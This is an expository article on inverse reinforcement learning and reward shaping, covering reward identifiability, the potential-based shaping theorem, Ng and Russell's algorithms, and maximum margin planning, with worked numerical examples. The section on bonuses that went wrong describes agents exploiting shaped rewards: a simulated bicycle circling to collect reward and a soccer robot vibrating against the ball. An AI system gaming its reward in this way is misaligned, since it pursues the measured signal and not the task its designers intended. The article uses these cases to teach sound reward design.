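# Inverse reinforcement learning and apprenticeship learning: recovering reward functions from observed behaviour

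## The problem of inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program receives a numerical reward for each action and learns, usually by trial and error, to maximise the total. IRL reverses this by starting from behaviour and looking for a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every action in every situation, under which that behaviour would make sense. Economists have worked on much the same problem since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice, the study of people who choose repeatedly among a few options while looking ahead.

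Some tasks have an obvious reward, such as chess, where a program can receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Others do not. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields, give scrambling an egg as a task for which reinforcement learning offers no guidance on the reward. Hand-written rewards also tend to leave things out. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a designer who wants a car to merge safely onto a busy freeway and gives it +1 for actions that bring its speed closer to a neighbouring car's and −1 for actions that do the opposite. The car will match the speed of the traffic, but nothing in this reward makes it keep a safe distance from the cars in front and behind. Recordings of real drivers merging are easier to obtain than a complete list of what those drivers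 care about.

Economists and other social scientists have a different reason for inferring rewards. They want to learn the existing preferences of the people they study. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, mentions labour economists who watch workers choose between job offers, and health economists who want to know how physicians trade risk against benefit when they choose a treatment. The data in such cases record situations and decisions but not the reward.

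### States, actions and value

Both fields describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, transition probabilities p(s′|s,a), a reward function r(s,a) and a discount factor γ. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state s′ given the present state s and action a. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action. The discount factor, which is between 0 and 1, is the weight on reward one step later. Economists call the reward per-period utility and write β for the discount factor.

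A small example illustrates the definitions. A student in state A can study or take a job. Studying gives a reward of 0 and leads to state B, in which the student is a graduate. Taking the job gives a reward of 1 and ends the process. A graduate receives a reward of 2, and the process ends. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. "Always study" is a policy for the student. (Economists often use the word for government measures such as taxes; here it always means a decision rule.) The value of a policy from a state s is the discounted total reward that an agent can expect by following it from there:

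V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

V(s) without the superscript is the highest value that any policy achieves from s, and an optimal policy is one that achieves it in every state. Q(s,a) is the discounted total from taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards. The Bellman equation ties these together:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′), where the sum runs over next states s′, and V(s) = max Q(s,a) over the actions a.

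One can solve the student's problem backwards. The end state has value 0 because nothing follows it, so V(B) = 2. Then Q(A, study) = 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while Q(A, job) = 1, so V(A) = 1.8 and studying is optimal. Studying is better only when 2γ > 1, so a student with the same rewards but γ = 0.4 would take the job.

Larger problems have loops and no last step to start from. The usual method is to guess V, put it into the right-hand side of the equation, and use the result as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the equation has only one solution, but the method can be slow when γ is close to 1.

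### The inverse problem

Now hide the three rewards. An observer sees the student study and then work as a graduate, and knows the value of γ and where each action leads. What can the observer conclude? If the student acts optimally, then

r(A, study) + 0.9 × r(B) ≥ r(A, job),

and that is all. The true rewards of 0, 2 and 1 satisfy the inequality. So do 0, 20 and 1.

Arora and Doshi state the general problem in the same terms. The researcher has a Markov decision process with the reward missing, together with either the demonstrator's whole policy or a set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and must find the reward function that best explains the policy or trajectories. In practice, usually only trajectories are available, and they seldom visit every state. The inference also depends heavily on two assumptions, that the observer knows the transition probabilities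 and that the demonstrator acts optimally or nearly so. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a set of lecture slides, lists the second among the usual premises of the field. The computation is also heavier than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because many methods have to solve the decision process again for each reward they try.

### Explaining, copying and predicting

Whether it matters that 2 and 20 both fit depends on why one wants the reward.

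The relative size of rewards matters a great deal when explaining why a student stays in education instead of taking a job. Saying that the student values a graduate's wage at twice the immediate job gives a different account of that student than saying twenty times, just as a physician who accepts a small risk for a large benefit differs from one who accepts a large risk for a small benefit.

If the goal is only for a machine to do what the student does, it does not matter which reward is inferred, since either will make the machine study. Behavioural cloning uses no reward. It trains a program by supervised learning to choose the action the demonstrator took in each recorded state, and it does not assume that the demonstrator is optimal. Apprenticeship learning infers a reward and uses it to try to match the demonstrator's performance. Abbeel and Ng (2004) state in *Apprenticeship Learning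 via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm may never recover the demonstrator's reward function, but that the learner will still perform nearly as well as the demonstrator as measured by that unknown reward. IRL is the step of inferring the reward, whatever the reward is then used for.

Sources define apprenticeship learning differently. Rawat and Rust list it as another name for behavioural cloning, while *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (2022) treats it as similar to IRL but separate. Abbeel and Ng's narrower usage is more helpful, because it distinguishes learners that reason about a goal from learners that only reproduce choices.

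Prediction is the hardest of the three aims. Suppose that studying no longer guarantees a degree: the student graduates with probability q, and otherwise the process ends with nothing. Studying is now worth 0.9 × q × 2 = 1.8q, and the job is still worth 1, so a student with the true rewards stops studying once q falls below 5/9, or about 0.56. At q = 0.5 the student takes the job, but a behavioural clone keeps studying because that is what the record contains. An observer who inferred a reward of 20 instead of 2 also predicts studying, and would do so until q fell below 1/18.

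The usual argument for inferring a reward, which Arora and Doshi attribute to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is that the reward still applies after such changes. A slight change in the environment, for instance in how noisy the transitions are, will probably make a learned policy unusable, but the learner can work out a new policy from the reward function. This is correct for the demonstrator's true reward, but an inferred reward must also be close enough to the true one in the respects that matter after the change, and we cannot tell from the student's record whether it is. Most disagreements about IRL are about when a reward that fits the behaviour also predicts the behaviour after circumstances change.

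Economists have the strongest interest in the answer because they often want to forecast the effects of policies that no government has tried. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past data cannot show directly what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred Danish consumers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and then computed what the same consumers would do under other rates. Gillingham and colleagues found that, if the inferred preferences are right, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

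Slides from a University of Toronto course describe an experiment in which a four-legged robot crosses a simple board while a teacher labels the best foot placements (about 20) and the best path for the body. An algorithm learns a reward function from these labels, and the robot uses it to plan its way across terrain it was not trained on. Copying the labelled footsteps would help little there because the good footholds are in different places.

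The three aims also call for different tests. Arora and Doshi advise against comparing the inferred reward with the true one number by number, because adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number does not change the optimal policy. Counting the states in which the two rewards lead to different actions is also misleading, because a single wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task. They prefer to compare the values of the two resulting policies, both computed with the true reward. This test suits the aim of copying, but it can be used only in experiments where the researcher knows the true reward. It also measures performance in only one environment, so it does not test prediction in others.

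### Feature expectations

A common way to narrow the search is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, quantities that the observer can measure, such as distance travelled or the number of collisions:

r(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + … + w_kφ_k(s,a) = w·φ(s,a).

The observer knows the features φ and has to find the weights w. Abbeel and Ng use driving as an example application. A driver weighs several things at once, and listing them is far easier than specifying how much each matters relative to the others.

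The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy accumulates on average, μ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ φ(s_t,a_t) ]. Because the weights are constants, they come out of the sum:

V^π = E[ Σ γᵗ w·φ(s_t,a_t) ] = w·μ(π), so if μ(π) = μ(π′), then V^π = V^π′ for every w.

A learner that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations therefore collects the same total reward as the demonstrator, whatever the weights are, so the learner does not need to know them.

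We can describe the student's reward with two features: the wage received, and effort, which is 1 for studying and 0 otherwise. If graduation is certain, studying has feature expectations (1.8, 1) and taking the job has (1, 0). The original rewards correspond to the weights (1, 0), which describe a student who cares about wages and is indifferent to effort. With a weight of −1 on effort, studying would be worth 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, and the job would be the better choice. If the weight on wages is 1, seeing the student study therefore shows that the weight on effort is at least −0.8.

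The observer estimates feature expectations by averaging the discounted totals over the recorded trajectories, and these estimates are prone to error when there are few trajectories. If the true chance of graduating is 0.8, the wage total for studying is 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44. But if only seven of ten recorded students graduate, the estimate is 1.26.

The result holds only under two conditions. First, the demonstrator's reward must be a weighted sum of the listed features. If the student also values the company of other students and nobody measured it, equal totals of wage and effort do not guarantee equal reward. Second, the transition probabilities must stay the same, because feature expectations depend on them as well as on the policy. A learner who studies matches the student as long as graduation is certain. If the chance of graduating drops to one half and the student switches to the job,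 a learner who keeps studying collects a wage total of 0.9, against the student's 1.

### Origins

The oldest version of the problem comes from control engineering, the theory of steering a physical system over time. Rudolf Kalman published *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* in 1964. According to *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kalman took a dynamical system and a control law and asked which functions the law was designed to optimise. Engineers call this inverse optimal control. Arora and Doshi instead use the term for methods that output a rule for choosing an action in each state, which would make it a form of imitation. Kalman's title fits the first meaning better.

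By 1973, the economist Daniel McFadden had developed a way to infer preferences from single choices among a few options. In 1987, John Rust extended it to people who choose repeatedly and look ahead, and estimated a decision maker's costs from records of bus engine replacements. In the 2026 survey, Rust and his coauthor Rawat describe the economic and machine learning literatures as having independent origins.

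Russell stated the problem for machine learning in a 1998 paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. Given measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of the physical environment, the observer must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. Arora and Doshi report that Russell thought this could supply computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are difficult to specify by hand. Varied circumstances make the reward easier to infer. Observing a student at several different chances of graduating reveals much more than observing them at only one, because the point at which the student stops studying narrows down what the degree is worth to them.

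Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) presented the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They took a more restricted case, in which the observer has one agent's optimal behaviour in one decision process. They named two uses: acquiring skilled behaviour through apprenticeship, and finding out which reward function a natural system is optimising. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) refer readers to the paper's introduction for the examples of bee foraging and songbird singing. A biologist cannot look up a bee's objective and must either assume a reward or infer one. Ng and Russell also found that the observed policy is optimal for a large set of reward functions. They called this problem degeneracy, and it is the general form of the difficulty in the student's inequality.

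A year before those algorithms appeared, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell published *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). It is about how a designer who already knows the reward can change it to make a program learn faster without changing which behaviour is optimal. The result matters for the inverse problem because if a change to the reward leaves optimal behaviour the same, no amount of watching an optimal agent in that environment can reveal the change.

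## Reward changes that leave optimal behaviour unchanged

Shaping the reward means adding extra rewards to a task so that a program learns it faster. The term comes from animal training. A dog that gets a treat only for bringing its owner's slippers may never get one, because it is unlikely to bring them by chance. The trainer therefore rewards smaller steps, first going into the closet, then going near the slippers, then picking them up (Parr, *Shaping*, lecture slides, 2024). A program that learns by trial and error has the same difficulty when the only reward comes at the end of a long task.

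### Bonuses that went wrong

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle circled near its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because part of every circle leads towards the goal and earned a reward each time. Parr's slides describe a soccer robot that gets a bonus for getting the ball and can end up vibrating against it to touch it repeatedly, without ever trying to score.

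Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a slide presentation of the 1999 paper under the same title, reduces the bicycle problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the right-hand end. Each step along the row has a reward of −1, the last step into the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step to the right, a step right earns 2 and a step left loses 1, so a step right and back again earns 1. The agent can repeat this forever and collect more than the single reward of 100 for reaching the goal.

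The solution is to penalise the bicycle for going back. Suppose the four positions are numbered 0, 3, 6 and 9, the goal is also numbered 9, and each move adds the new position's number minus the old one's to the reward. A step right still earns 2, but a step left now earns −4, so a round trip earns −2, as it did before the bonus was added.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer chooses any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. The extra reward for a move from s to s′ is

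F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The rewards r + F and r then have the same optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are, so the designer does not need to know those probabilities. University course notes titled *Reward Shaping* credit Evan Porteus with a similar result from 1975.

The proof starts from the Bellman equation, with a reward that may also depend on the next state:

Q(s,a) = Σ p(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′) ], where the maximum runs over the next action a′.

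Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Inside the brackets, add γΦ(s′) and take it away again within the maximum, which is possible because Φ(s′) is the same for every a′:

Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = Σ p(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q(s′,a′) − Φ(s′) ) ].

Now write Q′(s,a) for Q(s,a) − Φ(s). The line becomes

Q′(s,a) = Σ p(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + F(s,a,s′) + γ max Q′(s′,a′) ],

which is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward. That equation has only one solution, so Q′ gives the true values of actions under the shaped reward. In any one state, Q′ differs from Q by the same amount Φ(s) for all actions, so the best action under Q is also the best under Q′. (With γ = 1 the argument also needs a process that is certain to end.)

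One can also follow the rewards along a single path. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the sum for a path that visits s₀, s₁ and so on and ends in s_N:

Σ γᵗ [ r_t + γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) ] = Σ γᵗ r_t + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent gains the potential of each intermediate state when it arrives and loses the same amount when it leaves, so those terms cancel. The agent's actions don't affect Φ(s₀). Only the potential of the last state could affect a choice, and that potential has to be zero.

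Grześ gives an example in which nonzero potentials at the final states change the optimal choice. An agent chooses between two moves that both end the process, one with a reward of 0 and the other with a reward of 100. Its current state has potential 0, but the designer has given the first move's final state a potential of 1,000 and the second's a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent picks the first move whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. The same thing can happen when a designer cuts off training runs after a fixed number of steps, because each run then ends in whatever state the agent has reached. Klassen's potential of 9 at the goal does no harm, since there is only one final state and no discounting.

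The sum along a path does not assume that the agent acts optimally, so shaping lowers the value of every policy from a state s by the same Φ(s). A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best one before shaping therefore falls 0.1 short afterwards. *Reward Shaping* (2025) also concludes that shaping preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

### The student's rewards after shaping

The student's rewards are 0 for studying, 1 for the job and 2 for the graduate's work, and γ is 0.9. Take Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = 3 and a potential of 0 at the end. The new rewards are

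- studying: 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7
- the job: 1 + 0 − 1 = 0
- working as a graduate: 2 + 0 − 3 = −1.

The value of B is now −1, so studying is worth 1.7 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.8. The job is worth 0, so the student still studies. V(A) has fallen from 1.8 to 0.8 and V(B) from 2 to −1, each by that state's potential. Before shaping, studying was worth 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 more than the job, and it still is.

Some potentials help a learner more than others. If Φ equals V, with Φ(A) = 1.8 and Φ(B) = 2, the rewards become 0 for studying, −0.8 for the job and 0 for the graduate. Every state then has value 0, and the student can choose correctly by comparing immediate rewards alone. A designer who knew V would already have solved the problem, but a rough estimate of V can still speed up learning.

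### Other changes to the reward

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which the study notes *Inverse RL* state as follows: if F is not potential-based, there exist transition probabilities and a reward function for which no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it. Such an F can still be harmless in some environments. Suppose the student receives a bonus of 0.5 for studying and nothing else changes. No potential produces this bonus, because the unchanged rewards for the job and the graduate require Φ(A) = Φ(B) = 0. With the bonus, studying is worth 2.3 and the job 1, so the student still makes the right choice. But if the job pays 2, the student should take it, since studying is worth only 1.8 without the bonus, and the bonus makes the student study instead. A designer who does not know the environment can therefore rely only on potential-based bonuses.

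Parr explains the converse using loops. Without discounting, a bonus is safe if it adds up to zero around every closed loop of states. The total along a path then depends only on where the path starts and ends, just as the height a walker gains does not depend on the route, so a designer can assign a potential to each state. If a loop has a positive total, an agent can keep collecting the bonus by going around it, like the circling bicycle. The original proof also made an assumption about which transitions are possible. According to *Reward Shaping*, Jenner and colleagues replaced that assumption with a weaker one in 2022.

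Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is the other harmless change, because it multiplies the value of every policy by that number and so keeps their order. Adding a constant to every reward is harmless if the process never ends, because it amounts to shaping with the same potential everywhere. But it can change the optimal behaviour if some choices end the process sooner than others. For example, subtracting 1 from each of the student's rewards leaves −1 for studying, 0 for the job and 1 for the graduate. Studying is then worth −0.1, so the student takes the job, which is worth 0.

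### Faster learning

The 1999 paper tested shaping on square grids in which a program has to travel from one corner to the opposite one. Klassen describes the design. The program can try to move in any of four directions; a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. Each step costs 1 and there is no discounting, so V(s) is minus the expected number of steps to the goal. A program that aims for the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress per step, which suggests the potential

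Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal in squares) / 0.8.

Ng and colleagues compared learning with no shaping, with Φ₀ and with half of Φ₀.

The shaping potential Φ₀ is −12.5 ten squares from the goal and −11.25 nine squares away. A step closer therefore earns −1 + 1.25 = 0.25, and a step back earns −2.25. Because some moves go astray, aiming at the goal earns 0 per step on average, and aiming away from it earns −2. Without shaping, both earn −1, so the program can't tell whether it is heading the right way until it has reached the goal at least once. With half of Φ₀, the averages are −0.5 and −1.5, which still favour aiming at the goal.

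A harder version required the program to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. One potential assumed that the five stages were equally long. It was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where t is the estimated total number of steps and n is the number of stages completed, so it rose from −0.9t at the start to −0.1t once the program had all four flags. The other potential was a more finely tuned estimate. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reports that such potentials, based on distance and on subgoals, can substantially reduce learning time.

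Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, explain such gains through a "reward horizon", which concentrates the learner's exploration on a critical part of the environment.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learning program can get the benefit of shaping without any extra reward. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates of Q(s,a). After each step, the program computes an error, r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a), and adds a fixed fraction of it to Q(s,a). Wiewiora compared two learners. One receives the shaping reward F in addition to r. The other receives only r, but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates for every state s.

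Suppose both learners face the student's problem and first try studying. The shaped learner starts with estimates of 0 and receives 1.7, so its error is 1.7. The other starts with estimates of 1 in state A and 3 in state B and receives 0, so its error is 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7. In general, the potentials enter the shaped learner's error through the reward and the other learner's through the starting estimates. Equal errors lead to equal updates, so if the two learners have the same experiences, their errors stay equal. Their estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that chooses actions by the differences between estimates, as nearly all common rules do, therefore gives both learners the same probability of choosing each action.

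For a problem whose states fit in a table, Wiewiora recommends setting the starting estimates instead of shaping the reward. He also warns that a badly chosen potential can slow learning. When the starting estimates are below the true values, an agent may need time exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal even once. His result also implies that an observer with a complete record of how an agent learned could not tell whether it had a shaped reward or started with different estimates.

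### The theorem read backwards

In the inverse problem, the student's choices fit the rewards 0, 1 and 2 (for studying, the job and the graduate's work) and the rewards 1.7, 0 and −1 equally well. Under the first set, the student studies for the graduate's wage, while under the second, the student enjoys studying and dislikes the work that follows. With Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = 2, the rewards are 0.8, 0 and 0, which describe a student who cares only about studying. No amount of data on optimal choices in this environment can show which set is right.

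Shaping cannot change the advantage of studying, r(A, study) + 0.9 × r(B) − r(A, job), which is 0.8 for all three sets. Rescaling can turn 0.8 into any positive number, so the observer learns only that the advantage is positive. Economists often reduce this ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state.

This freedom can also help reduce computation. Solving the decision problem for each trial reward takes more computation the further ahead the solver has to look. *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping* (2023) proposes replacing each trial reward with a shaped version that requires less looking ahead.

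### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend the 1999 result from optimal policies to other kinds of evidence. For each kind, they ask which changes to the reward would leave the data the same, even with unlimited data. Their rewards may depend on the next state, so optimal behaviour is also unchanged by a redistribution, their term for a change that keeps the average reward for each state and action. Suppose that studying leads to graduation with probability 0.8, and that a redistribution adds 1 to the reward for graduating and −4 to the reward for failing. The average change is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so the student behaves as before.

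| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any two pieces of behaviour | Rewards for impossible moves |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state; rewards for moves that no run can reach |
| Softmax choice probabilities in every state | Shaping; redistribution |
| All optimal actions in every state | Shaping; redistribution; rescaling; any other change that keeps the same actions optimal |
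| Recorded runs of an optimal agent | All of those, and almost any change in states the agent never visits |

Under the softmax rule, the agent chooses better actions more often but not always. With a noise scale of 1, a student whose advantage from studying is 0.8 studies with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 0.69. The rewards 0, 1 and 2 and the rewards 1.7, 0 and −1 both give this probability, so an observer cannot detect shaping from the student's mistakes. Doubling the rewards would raise the probability to 0.83, so an observer who knows the noise scale can detect rescaling.

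In a comparison, a person says which of two pieces of behaviour is better. If the pieces are complete runs, studying and then working as a graduate is worth 1.8 and the job is worth 1. Shaping changes these values to 0.8 and 0, so the difference stays the same. If the person compares a single period of studying with the job, the original rewards are 0 and 1, which favour the job, but the shaped rewards are 1.7 and 0, which favour studying. Shaping can therefore be detected from comparisons of short pieces, but not from choices.

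Skalse and colleagues also found that a judge who makes mistakes can be more informative than a perfect one. A perfect judge's choices show only which of two runs is better. If the mistakes follow the softmax rule, the judge picks the worse run more often when the two are close in value, so the frequency of mistakes also shows how far apart they are. This depends heavily on the mistakes following that exact rule and on each comparison being repeated many times.

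The last two rows of the table go beyond shaping and rescaling. Give the student a third option in state A, a year of travel with a reward of 0.5 that ends the process. Cutting this reward to −5 is neither shaping nor rescaling, but studying remains the best choice. In general, a new reward R₂ has the same optimal actions as the old one if and only if there is a function Ψ of states for which

Σ p(s′|s,a) [ R₂(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s) for every s and a, with equality exactly when a was optimal before.

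Ψ is the new value function. It can take any values, and the reward of a non-optimal action can be arbitrarily low.

Skalse and colleagues call an ambiguity tolerable if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same answer to the question at hand. Nearly every data source they compare is good enough for working out how to act optimally in the same environment. Perfect comparisons are an exception when outcomes are uncertain, because knowing that someone prefers 2 to 1 and 1 to 0 does not reveal whether they would give up a certain 1 for an even chance of 2 or 0. Optimal choices leave too much ambiguity to determine why the student studies, and this ambiguity can be just as serious for forecasts under changed transition probabilities.

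Combining data sources helps only if they leave different ambiguities about the reward. An observer could detect shaping but not redistribution from the values Q(s,a), and redistribution but not all shaping from the exact total rewards of complete runs. Skalse and colleagues found that most sources from one environment leave similar ambiguities, and they suggest collecting data from several environments. Their results also assume that the observer is right about the process that produced the data, and they point out that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or perfectly softmax.

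## All the rewards that fit an optimal policy: Ng and Russell's algorithms of 2000

The 1999 theorem describes changes to a reward that nobody can detect by watching an optimal agent, but it does not list the rewards the agent might have. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives an exact test for whether a reward fits an observed policy, and three algorithms that each choose one of the rewards that pass.

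### The condition

To shorten the algebra, Ng and Russell let the reward depend only on the state, so R is a list with one number per state. For each action a, P_a is a table whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability of moving to s′ after taking a in s. The numbering of actions is arbitrary, so we can call the observed action a1 in every state.

If the agent always takes a1, its values satisfy V = R + γP_a1 V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, so its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when the agent starts from s. Multiplying by R adds up the rewards from those visits.

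Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition from here. Taking an action a once in state s, and a1 from then on, is worth R(s) plus γ times the expected value of the next state. R(s) is the same for every action, so only the next state matters, and a1 is optimal everywhere if and only if P_a1 V ≥ P_a V in every row, for every other action a. Putting in the expression for V gives

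(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a1.

The left side has one number for each state, the value the agent would lose at the next step by taking a instead of a1. With 25 states and four actions there are 25 × 3 = 75 inequalities. All are linear in R, so if two rewards fit, their sum also fits.

Any constant reward, including R = 0, satisfies the condition for any policy, because it makes all actions equally good. Requiring a1 to be strictly better than the alternatives would exclude these rewards, but rewards arbitrarily close to zero would still satisfy the condition, as Vaidyanath points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the paper.

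Take an agent with two states and two actions. One action always leads to state 1, the other always leads to state 2, and the agent always takes the second. Then

V(1) = R(1) + γV(2) and V(2) = R(2) + γV(2), so V(2) − V(1) = R(2) − R(1).

In both states, the loss from deviating is therefore R(2) − R(1), and the condition reduces to R(2) ≥ R(1). The rewards (0, 1), (0.9, 1) and (−5, −4) all satisfy it.

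### Choosing one reward

Ng and Russell choose among the fitting rewards with a linear programme, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities and which standard software solves quickly. The programme looks for a reward under which the observed action beats the next best action by as much as possible, added up over all states. Without a limit it could make this gap as large as it liked, so every reward must lie between −R_max and R_max. The programme also subtracts λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, on the grounds that small rewards are simpler. (Parr's version adds up the gaps to all the other actions instead of using only the next best.)

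In the two-state example with R_max = 1, the programme maximises

2[R(2) − R(1)] − λ[ |R(1)| + |R(2)| ].

Moving either reward away from zero in the favourable direction adds 2 per unit to the objective, and the penalty subtracts λ per unit. The answer is (−1, 1) if λ is below 2 and (0, 0) if λ is above 2. The agent's behaviour, which is the same in both cases, shows only that R(2) is at least R(1). The bound and the penalty determine the rest of the answer. If the rewards had to lie between 0 and 1, a small λ would give (0, 1).

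Such a threshold, λ₀, exists in general. Vaidyanath reports that above it the programme returns a reward of zero everywhere, and below it the reward stays well away from zero. Ng and Russell recommend a value just under λ₀, which gives the simplest reward that still explains some of the observed behaviour.

Adding a third state shows that a larger penalty λ gives a "simpler" reward, one that is nonzero in fewer states. Each of three actions now leads to its own state, and the agent always goes to state 3. The programme returns (−1, −1, 1) if λ is below 1.5, (0, 0, 1) if λ is between 1.5 and 3, and (0, 0, 0) if λ is above 3.

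This preference can lead to wrong predictions. Suppose the true rewards are (0, 0.9, 1), and that after some change the third action lands in state 1 half the time. The third action now yields 0.5 on average and the second yields 0.9, so the agent switches to the second. Under both (−1, −1, 1) and (0, 0, 1), the agent would stay with the third action. The observed behaviour gave no evidence of how much the agent liked state 2, and the programme's rule treats the rejected states as equally bad.

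### Large state spaces and recorded trajectories

The programme needs a table of all states, which is impossible if the state is, for example, a car's position and speed. Ng and Russell's second algorithm therefore writes the reward as a weighted sum of features. The policy's value is then linear in the weights, and so are the conditions. There are infinitely many conditions, one for each state and alternative action, so the algorithm checks a large sample of states.

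The features may be too crude to express any useful reward that makes the observed policy exactly optimal. The algorithm therefore allows violations but counts them double. For example, if the observed action is better by 3 in one state and worse by 1 in another, the total is 3 − 2 = 1.

The third algorithm does not need the policy itself, only recorded trajectories. It also needs a simulator and a method for finding the best policy under any given reward. It starts with a random policy and repeats these steps:

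1. Estimate the feature expectations of the demonstrator and of each policy found so far.
2. Find the weights that make the demonstrator's value exceed the values of those policies by the largest total, again counting shortfalls double.
3. Compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the list.

Vaidyanath notes that the loop has no fixed end: it runs until the user is satisfied with the result.

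The third algorithm can recover the wrong reward, as the earlier student example shows. Studying has feature expectations (1.8, 1) for wage and effort, and taking the job has (1, 0). If the first policy on the list is to take the job, the algorithm maximises 0.8w₁ + w₂. With weights limited to between −1 and 1, it returns (1, 1), which describes a student who enjoys effort as much as wages, although the true weights were (1, 0). The best policy under (1, 1) is to study, which matches the observed behaviour, so the algorithm has nothing left to correct. But if the chance of graduating fell to one half, (1, 1) would make studying worth 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 and the job 1, whereas the real student would take the job.

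### The tests

Ng and Russell tested the algorithms on small problems with known rewards. The first was a 5 × 5 grid in which only one square carried a reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* reproduces the results, in which the recovered rewards became simpler as λ increased.

The second was the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car has to get up a hill. The state consists of position and velocity, and the true reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the goal. The algorithm could build its reward only from 26 bell-shaped features of position, and the reward it found had the same general structure as the true one.

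The third test used sampled trajectories in a continuous version of the grid, a square with sides of length 1. Each action moved the agent 0.2 in the chosen direction, plus some noise. The true reward was 1 in a corner square with sides of length 0.2 and 0 elsewhere. Using two-dimensional bell-shaped features, the algorithm found reasonable solutions.

These results show that the algorithms work when their assumptions hold. The demonstrators were optimal, and a penalty on the size of R favours a reward in a single square. Each test inferred and judged the reward in the same environment, so none shows whether the reward would predict behaviour in another. Parr calls the trajectory algorithm neither very practical nor efficient, but an important first step.

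### Requiring a margin

Robot route planning gave researchers a reason to develop the idea further. A planner needs a cost for every cell of a map, and engineers usually set these costs by hand and adjust them until the robot behaves well. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, learn the costs from example paths that a person has drawn. For each example, they require

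w·f(example path) + slack ≥ w·f(other path) + loss(other path), for every other path.

Here f is the path's feature totals, such as the amount of vegetation it crosses. The loss measures how far the other path departs from the example, for instance by counting the cells it visits that the teacher did not. The slack is a permitted violation. The method chooses weights w that keep both w and the slack small.

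The loss rules out the trivial answer w = 0, which gives the example and every other path the same reward, so the example cannot win by the required margin. The margin is larger for paths with a larger loss, so the example must beat a very bad path by more than a slightly different one.

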